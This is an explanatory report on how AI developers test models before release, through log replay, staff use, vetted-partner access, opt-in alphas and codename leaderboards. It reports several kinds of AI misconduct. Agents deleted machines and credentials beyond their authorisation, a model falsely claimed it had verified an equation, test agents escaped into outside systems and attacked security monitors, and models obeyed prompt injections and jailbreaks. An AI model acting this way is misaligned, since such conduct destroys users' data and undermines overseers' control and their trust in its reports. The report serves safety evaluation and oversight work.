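Regulators and independent auditors have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. They replayed 100,000 conversations for each of three models. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better on a given measure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

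That would be a poor basis for approving a release, but an outsider could use it to decide where to look. For the dishonest behaviours, OpenAI's graders also read the model's private reasoning, which companies seldom share. Without that reasoning, the average error on those behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

Any developer that uses this method, including OpenAI, can miss rare faults. If a developer replays 200,000 conversations and finds no case of some behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per 100,000. That figure is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, estimated by the usual rule of dividing three by the sample size. At that rate, a service that writes 100 million replies a day would produce 1,500 cases daily. The researchers suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this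 afterwards, but they have not yet built this into the method.

Old conversations also contain no examples of people using features that did not exist yet. If an update lets the model control a browser for the first time, the developer will learn very little from last month's chats about how it behaves there, and needs people to try the feature. OpenAI's study also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons, so its forecasts do not cover someone who uploads a contract and asks what it means.

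### What staff find, and why they are unusual users

Employees can give a new model real work with real files and watch what it does. While OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent, the company checked their sessions with an automated monitor that rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system.

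OpenAI describes three cases that the monitor flagged. In one, an employee had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone. In another, it edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, knowing that it had not. In the third, a job could not read its files, so the model searched hidden stores of login credentials and copied some to another machine to get the job running again.

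A replay of staff tasks had also indicated more level 3 behaviour than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of actual staff use found an increase of similar size. This agreement supports using replay for agents, but it is an imperfect test of forecasting because some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's staff may see a model exceed what users have allowed more often than customers will, because staff often run it at the highest reasoning effort. OpenAI suspects that this setting partly explains why the model persisted past those limits. System prompts that urge persistence can make the problem worse.

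For other faults, the bias is in the opposite direction. Employees seldom turn to a coding agent for comfort after a bereavement, and none of them is a young teenager. They also know enough to object. One employee's protest stopped the model from doing further damage to the virtual machines, and somebody's challenge exposed the false claim about the equation. A customer who couldn't read the code might not have objected to either. Staff may also be using a different build of the product from the one customers receive.

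OpenAI therefore treats these results as evidence about the risks of using the model inside the company, not as a direct measure of its safety for customers. It released GPT-5.6 anyway, reasoning that such behaviour was still rare in absolute terms, and advised people to supervise the model on long coding tasks.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than three months after GPT-5.6 went live, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for much the same two faults. It cancelled the release in late September 2026, a month before the model was due. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal account of the faults. According to that account, the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services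 even where this might be unsafe.

OpenAI had expected the model to be a major advance over GPT-6 Astra in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that avoiding laziness trades off against staying within the scope of a task. Training a model to get past obstacles may also lead it to work around missing permissions.

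An A/B test might well have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra, since people like an agent that seems to finish the job. OpenAI found the faults because it measured them directly. Kanchwala writes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on keeping to its authorised scope and one on reporting its actions. The case is better evidence for having the right offline tests than for staff use.

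Why OpenAI held this model back is unclear, since it had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also overstepped and misreported more than its predecessor. One likely reason is that an Astra model can break into well-protected systems on its own, so an unauthorised step could do far more harm. OpenAI had also raised its standards after an accident that summer, which happened when no customer was using the model.

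### Harm before any release

In mid-2026 several developers found that models had left the closed environments in which they were being tested. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, along with 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded in its own cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 carried out most of the 19, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's case, agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers.

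After later tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public service at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the agents were more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been in public use. Evaluators often switch safeguards off to see what a model can do, so an early test can carry more risk than a late one, even though it exposes fewer people. A developer therefore has to secure the test environment before the first test.

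OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident while it tightened network isolation and monitoring, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. It also turned the hardest tasks from the hacking test into a trap to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

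The improvement looked smaller in replay. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This result is a better guide to what Astra would do in a customer's code, because the staff tasks were ordinary work, whereas the trap closely resembled an accident that OpenAI already knew about and was working to prevent.

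## Releasing a dangerous capability to vetted organisations first

A model can work exactly as intended and still be dangerous to release, because some people would use it to do harm. One response is to give it first to organisations that the developer has vetted. The aims are to keep the capability from attackers for a while and to give defenders time to prepare for when attackers have something similar, whereas replay and staff use are meant to find faults. Even if the release keeps the capability from attackers, defenders may still be unprepared if they get little done in that time.

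### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. On 14 February it described four sizes of the model but published only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam and abuse. It published the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November.

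In the meantime OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. Readers surveyed by Cornell University researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector was about 95% accurate on the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

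The lack of misuse could mean that the delay had worked or that it had been unnecessary. Some critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity. Hugh Zhang argued in *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that people learn to distrust fakes once they know how easy they are to make, as they did with Photoshop. In August, more than two months before OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

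OpenAI also could not take GPT-2 back, because anyone could download the weights and keep them. The restricted models of 2026 run on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can screen requests, keep records and cut a customer off. Defenders also have a more definite task for the extra time, which is to find and patch flaws in their software.

### Claude Mythos Preview

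On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not make generally available. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

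Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and a public report within 90 days. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

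OpenAI took a different approach a week after the Mythos announcement, opening its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who could verify their identities. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it initially gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less security work, only to a limited group of vetted companies and researchers.

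The two approaches have since become more alike. Anthropic now accepts applications under published criteria, and OpenAI reserves its strongest cybersecurity models for organisations it has approved.

### Checking applicants, keeping records and relaxing safeguards

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three levels of access the company has offered since 6 October 2026. In the table, "exploit" means code that takes advantage of a flaw.

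| Level | Who may apply | Work allowed | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

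Identity is easier to check than purpose. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. To judge purpose, Anthropic asks what the applicant does and, for the higher levels, requires proof. A small firm that tests other companies' security needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent work statement, test report or client reference. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

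The developer also needs records of use, because evidence that an applicant does security work cannot show what someone at that firm will later ask the model. Anthropic keeps traffic to its Mythos models for 30 days by default, logs every time a person looks at it and does not train on it. Some customers with existing exemptions can still use the models with no retention, which would make any misuse by them harder to reconstruct.

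Anyone who steals a vetted user's login gets that user's access, so Anthropic requires multi-factor login. At the higher levels, it also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual accounts since 1 September.

The developer then has to decide which safeguards to relax, and removing one layer may change very little. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a basic level called Blue and a higher one called Red. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login check. With the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Blue removed the outer filters, but the figure rose only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and offered through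 Red, completed 95.0%.

Vetting customers also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions, as Mythos 5 did in July while AISI, a trusted tester, was running it. OpenAI acknowledges this risk and urges Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out.

Another option is to withhold the model and share only its results. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot prompt the model, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. It seems a sensible way to reach hospitals and small utilities that would never pass, or need to pass, the stricter checks.

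### When access widens

Anthropic made general release conditional on safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it called robust enough. It gave no threshold in either post, so an outsider cannot tell what changed in that week.

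Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for risky requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The public therefore got the model without most of its hacking ability. Anthropic did the same in September, releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

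The first general release lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The bypass was minor if Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is right that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A developer planning such a release should work out beforehand how to remove access from one group without removing it from everyone.

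OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. Before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests with known kinds of jailbreak, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection, such as classifiers, had to catch the remaining 8.5%. According to Notebookcheck, the first organisations got Astra on 3 September and the rollout reached ordinary Plus subscribers a day later, which left little time for patching.

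Access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity uses has expanded much more slowly. Blue users were due to get them after the first testers, but in late November OpenAI still applied standard safeguards when Blue users ran Astra, unless their organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval, and GPT-6 Cyber required both Red approval and a separate approval.

### What defenders did with the time

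Finding flaws was the easy part of the project. *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, says that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing the model.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did worse. Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 projects, and the model had flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough.

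Maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws, of all severities, that Anthropic had disclosed. These figures come from the company's dashboard, as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the patched share at roughly 6% of disclosed flaws and less than 1% of all flaws discovered. The second figure is misleading because it compares patches to open-source projects with a total that includes flaws in partners' own products, for which nobody has published a full count of fixes.

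The six per cent figure was also early. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches in its count. But the company acknowledged that the low number of patches reflected a problem, because its reports were adding to the workload of maintainers who already had too many flaws to fix.

Companies fixing their own code were much quicker, using Claude Security with the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So the head start helped organisations with paid engineers far more than it helped volunteers, and a longer restriction alone would not have changed that. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, but these will help only if they lead to patches and not just more reports.

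Nobody could know how long the head start would last. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating on 1 September, less than five months after the Mythos announcement. OpenAI restricted the capability too, so this did not give it to attackers, but a rival that released a similar model without safeguards could end the head start immediately.

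Anthropic's generally available models also caught up with its restricted ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test with its safeguards off, against 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Restricting one model is of little use once the company's ordinary models can do the same things. Anthropic's October rules therefore cover Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

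### Who was left out

By June Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, but it estimated that month that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. The first group was mostly technology companies, and power, water and healthcare were poorly represented until the June expansion. After the export controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations first, while foreign partners waited.

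Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm without access has to compete with firms that have it. OpenAI's broader verification partly addresses this complaint, and the company has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access for local governments, community banks and others. However, somebody could steal or misuse any extra account, and that risk is the reason for restricting access.

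### What vetted users cannot reveal

Vetted users are good at finding faults that affect their own work. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests, and OpenAI trained its successor to refuse less. But vetted users' experience is a poor guide to how the public will fare, partly because few of them ask a chatbot for personal advice.

The larger problem is that the vetted partners use a different product from the public. Mythos Preview's partners had a model that would help with security work, whereas the public got one with classifiers meant to prevent it. The partners' months of use could not show how often those classifiers would interrupt an ordinary programmer or how soon someone would get past them. Anthropic depended on red teamers and the launch itself to find out.

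A developer can first test the safeguards with the public on a weaker model. Anthropic announced in April that it would do this with an Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. Such a trial can measure false alarms well, but it is less informative about jailbreaks because attackers have more reason to break the safeguards on a stronger model.

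## Running an opt-in alpha for voice, browser and computer-use features

A feature meant for the general public needs testers who will use it for everyday purposes, such as booking restaurants or talking about their day, whereas security firms can test a hacking tool. Developers often find these everyday testers through an opt-in alpha, which OpenAI promised in 2025 for some ChatGPT updates. The better-documented alphas introduced new ways of using a model, such as speaking to it aloud or letting it operate a web browser. In the published accounts, red teamers found most of the serious faults before volunteers got access, and developers have disclosed little about what the volunteers added.

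### What text tests miss

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice partly by turning written prompts into synthetic speech and scoring transcripts of the replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model avoided unsafe answers almost as often in audio (93% of cases) as in text (95%).

A transcript doesn't record whose voice the model used. In rare cases during testing, the model began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. Synthetic speech also lacks the background noise, echoes and interruptions of a real call, and OpenAI saw anecdotal signs that such disturbances weakened the model's safeguards.

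People may also grow attached to a voice. Some early testers spoke to GPT-4o as if it were a companion, saying things like "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks seemed harmless but wanted to study what happens over longer periods. An alpha can run for months, long enough to look for effects that would not appear in a red teamer's short session.

A browser agent looks at web pages and clicks and types for the user. Strangers write most of what it reads, and any of them can attempt a prompt injection, which is text planted in a page, email or document to get the model to follow it as an instruction. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which an email posing as a message from an employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene". Claude deleted the user's emails without checking first.

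Agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, the company's first browser agent, made 13 harmful errors when OpenAI tested it, before adding safeguards, on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. A user could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. A user may notice a wrong date when reading a chatbot's answer, but may never check a reminder that an agent has already set.

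### Limiting what an unfinished agent can do

The simplest protection is to block the riskiest uses. Operator refused to trade shares or make bank transfers, and in a test on invented examples it caught 94% of such high-risk requests. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, could not use sites for financial services, adult content or pirated material, and users could allow or forbid other sites individually. However, if an alpha excludes banks, the developer learns nothing from it about how the agent behaves on a bank's website. A developer that later lifts the block should treat banking as a new feature and test it with a few people first.

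For actions that remain allowed, the agent can ask the user before it commits them to anything. In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, and OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that reduction applied evenly, serious errors would fall from five per 100 tasks to about one per 200.

That estimate depends on people reading what they approve. Someone who has approved forty correct purchases may not look closely at the next one. During an alpha, the developer can measure this by recording how quickly people approve each request and how often they say no. On email sites and other sensitive pages, Operator also had a "watch mode" that paused the agent when the user stopped paying attention.

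OpenAI added a separate monitor that paused Operator when a page seemed to contain a prompt injection. It caught all but one of 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. At that rate, a task that takes 50 screens has about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms occur at random. People who see many false alarms learn to dismiss them. The monitor has the advantage of being quick to update. After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, engineers raised its detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

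The developer can fix problems quickly only if it can find out what went wrong. For an agent, the log has to include the screen the model saw, the action it took, any confirmation it requested and the user's answer. A report button should attach the relevant part of the log, because an engineer can do almost nothing with a complaint like "it did something odd with my email". The developer also has to search the logs for problems nobody reported, since users may not notice a well-hidden prompt injection. The logs will contain private emails and documents, so the developer should tell volunteers this before they join and let only a few employees read the logs.

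### The voice alpha of 2024

OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in spring 2024 and planned to start an alpha in late June, but postponed it by a month. The company said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content and preparing its servers for millions of users.

A few people got GPT-4o's voice feature early by mistake, which OpenAI confirmed. *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (Willison, 2024) links to a recording by one of them, in which the model tells a spooky story and adds thunder sound effects. The accident did no reported harm, but a developer that is still fixing a feature's safeguards also needs to check that its access controls work.

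By then, more than 100 red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had tested the model in four phases from March to June. In the first phase, ten people tested single exchanges on an early version. In the last, 65 people held live conversations in the iPhone app, much as customers would.

To prevent voice imitation, OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices and added a classifier that compared its speech with the preset voice as it talked and cut it off if the two didn't match. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, though about one alarm in 20 was false. OpenAI also instructed the model not to sing during the alpha, to avoid reproducing copyrighted music.

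The alpha began at the end of July with a small group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. Quartz reported that OpenAI would invite more people over the following weeks. VentureBeat noted that it was unclear how OpenAI had picked the first users, so outsiders could not judge how representative they were.

According to VentureBeat, when OpenAI opened the feature to paying US customers in September, it said it had used what it had learned since the alpha to improve accents in popular foreign languages and the speed and smoothness of conversation. Red teamers had already heard the model speak foreign languages with a non-native accent, so the accent problem was not entirely a discovery of the alpha. The volunteers almost certainly did not discover the voice imitation either, because OpenAI described it, along with a finished safeguard, in a document published about nine days after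 the alpha began.

These lessons are about quality, not safety. Perhaps the safeguards worked and there was little else to report. But the group may have been too small or too healthy to reveal problems such as emotional dependence, or OpenAI may have kept some findings to itself.

### Operator and its successors

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a "research preview" for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan. OpenAI gave a good reason for limiting the release, which was that its red teamers might have missed the worst that could happen on the real web. It had advised them not to cause real harm, so in some cases they attacked mock websites and email accounts they had set up themselves.

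OpenAI collected 31 prompt injections that had worked on earlier versions of the model. Without protection, 62% of them worked. Better instructions reduced this to 47%, and 23% worked on the final model. Staff reviewed the remaining cases by hand and thought only one was truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes how a security researcher paid for one month's subscription to use the preview and demonstrated how an attacker could use the agent to steal a user's data. This was a new demonstration of prompt injection, a risk OpenAI already knew about in general. But it came from someone OpenAI had not hired, and at a good time to learn of an attack, while the product was still open only to a small group.

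In March OpenAI offered the underlying model to selected API developers. It warned them that the model was less reliable outside a browser and completed only 38.1% of tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a whole computer. Later that spring it replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3 and further trained on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse.

ChatGPT agent followed in July. It combined Operator's browser with a research tool and a terminal for running code. OpenAI expected it to reach more people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares it with both versions of Operator. Higher scores are better in every row.

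| What the model did in tests | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored planted instructions in the browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisted attacks that told it to go and fetch data | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asked for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

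ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator on every measure except the first. Some of the gaps are small, and OpenAI notes that the injection scores cover only the model, not the monitors and other protections around it. It also reports that ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation at least 99.9% of the time before the most critical actions, such as payments. Still, six months of experience with Operator did not guarantee a successor that was safer in every respect, so a developer that puts a new model into a tested product has to measure everything again.

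OpenAI compensated with tighter limits at launch. It switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not steal what the service had stored about a user. It also allowed the terminal to download only images and certain datasets. OpenAI said it might revisit both decisions.

### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic began its pilot in August 2025 with 1,000 Max plan subscribers recruited through a waiting list. Its staff had already used early versions to manage calendars and draft emails. It had also run 123 test attacks covering 29 scenarios, and the new defences reduced the share that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. In a separate set of four attack types that exploit browser features, such as form fields invisible to humans, the defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

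Anthropic gave volunteers the agent although more than one in ten test attacks on it still succeeded, and advised them to start with trusted sites and avoid financial, legal and medical ones. Two days earlier, Simon Willison had predicted that the idea of such an extension was "fatally flawed". In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) nevertheless credited the company with devoting most of its announcement to the security risks.

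Whether 11.2% was acceptable depends on how often people encounter attacks. The danger is modest for a volunteer who meets one hostile page a year, but someone who receives a hostile email every day would soon be in trouble. A pilot can measure how often attacks occur among its own members, which laboratory tests can't, but Anthropic's announcements of the pilot and its later expansion don't report this.

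In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. By then Anthropic was using a tougher test, in which an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against the older Sonnet 4 model with the original safeguards, and 1.4% of the time against the new Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The safeguards account for most of the difference, since the rate for Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards was 2.0%.

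Anthropic attributed the progress to training on simulated attacks, better classifiers and expert red teaming. It did not mention any attack that a pilot user found, so the pilot's contribution is unknown. It warned that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

Later results vary widely with the task. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 a single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards. After 200 attempts the rate was 78.6%, and safeguards reduced this only to 57.1%. The model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment. A developer therefore cannot use a good score in one setting to justify an alpha in another.

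*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, reports that one of 148 browser attacks succeeded against the company's restricted Mythos Preview without safeguards. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. These rates come from different tests, so they don't show a single trend, but the improvement since the pilot is large, and Willison's prediction looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

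Zero out of 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and real attackers will try things that are not among the 129 scenarios. The result also covers only one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer ones in November, and a developer should check the figures for the model it plans to use.

### Who volunteers, and who does not

An opt-in alpha can go well because the people the feature would have harmed never joined. Suppose a service has 10 million users and 1% of them, 100,000 enthusiasts, join a voice alpha. Suppose also that 50,000 of the 10 million are so lonely or unwell that they could become harmfully dependent on a warm, attentive voice, and that one in 50 of those vulnerable users would.

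A random 1% of users would include 500 of these vulnerable people, and about ten would come to harm, which a careful developer might notice. But if vulnerable people volunteer at only a twentieth of the usual rate, the alpha will include just 25 of them. The expected number of cases then falls to 0.5, and there is about a 60% chance that the alpha will have none, even though 1,000 people would come to harm after full release.

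These numbers are invented, and the bias could also go the other way, since lonely people might be especially keen to try a talking companion. The developer has to find out which is true of its volunteers. Enlarging the alpha is an inefficient way to find more cases. In this example, doubling it to 200,000 volunteers would still leave more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none. Inviting 10,000 users at random would reach 50 vulnerable people, twice as many as in the original alpha of 100,000. Some would decline, but the developer could at least compare those who accepted with those who did not.

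The real alphas were far from random samples. Operator's first users lived in the United States and paid $200 a month. Anthropic asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers were not "safety-critical or otherwise sensitive". This was a sensible way to protect volunteers, but Anthropic could not learn from the pilot what would happen to the people it excluded. Developers shouldn't recruit people in crisis to test an unfinished product, but they can ask clinicians to play such users in tests, and can watch much more closely for signs of dependence when access widens.

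Attackers are missing for a different reason. They don't have to join an alpha to attack a browser agent, because a hostile web page works on any agent that visits it. But planting such pages is hardly worth a criminal's time when only 1,000 people scattered across the web use the agent, though it may be when millions do. The developer can therefore infer little from a pilot with few attacks about how many will follow a full release. It has to arrange attacks itself, by hiring red teamers or paying outsiders for the flaws they find.

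### Deciding when to let more people in

Neither company published a threshold for expanding its alpha. OpenAI said the timing of its voice release depended on meeting a "high safety and reliability bar", and Anthropic wanted its attack rates "much closer to zero". Standards this vague are easy to declare met once a launch date is near, so the developer should write down numerical thresholds before the first volunteer joins.

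A workable rule for a browser agent might require that it take no irreversible action without confirmation in 3,000 tasks where it should ask. If it met that standard, its true failure rate on such tasks would be below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. An alpha of 1,000 people could reach that total in days. The tasks should come from many people, because one person placing the same grocery order 300 times adds very little evidence.

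Expanding the audience and the agent's powers at different times also makes problems easier to trace. OpenAI did both at once when it launched ChatGPT agent, adding a terminal and opening access to more people. If complaints had risen afterwards, it would have been hard to tell whether the new tool or the new users were responsible.

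## Testing unreleased models under codenames on public leaderboards

Volunteers in an alpha know whose product they are trying, and their opinion of the company can affect how they judge the product. A codename test avoids this by hiding the developer's name. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5 as "summit", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Such tests are good for finding which of several versions people prefer, but they reveal much less about whether a version is safe. A developer that tries many versions can also easily overrate the winner.

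### How Arena works

The best-known site for testing models under codenames is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. It is now a company that also sells evaluations to AI developers. It had more than 3 million users and 2 million votes a month when it announced that service in LMArena's *New Product*.

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to its *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count. If a model is unreleased, the visitor learns only its codename.

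Arena calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. It finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can rank models that have never been compared directly. If one model scores d points higher than another, its expected share of the votes between them, excluding ties, is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 100-point lead therefore corresponds to winning 64% of those votes, and a 10-point lead to winning 51.4%.

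Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the rules for unreleased models. Each model gets its own anonymous label. Arena collects votes until the score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws the model. It then gives the developer the results privately and takes the model off the site. It also shares the conversations, after removing personal details with software. A developer may test several variants of a model if Arena has room for them. At least one model in every pair must already be public.

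Once Arena starts testing a released model, the developer cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. If a codenamed variant does badly, however, the developer can drop it without the public learning its score.

Testing unreleased models on public leaderboards is common. LMArena (2025) reported that by its second anniversary, in spring 2025, it had evaluated more than 400 models and conducted more than 300 pre-release evaluations.

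### How people unmask a codename

Visitors who work out which company made a model are no longer judging it blind. Arena filters out votes where an answer reveals the model's identity, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Arena has applied its filters more consistently since January 2026. However, visitors can still recognise a model's familiar style.

In late April 2024 a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the site, and many visitors guessed that it came from OpenAI. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, had a rule allowing tests of unreleased models, which Willison (2024) quoted on 30 April. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o two weeks later, one of its researchers confirmed that the company had been testing a version on the site as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot".

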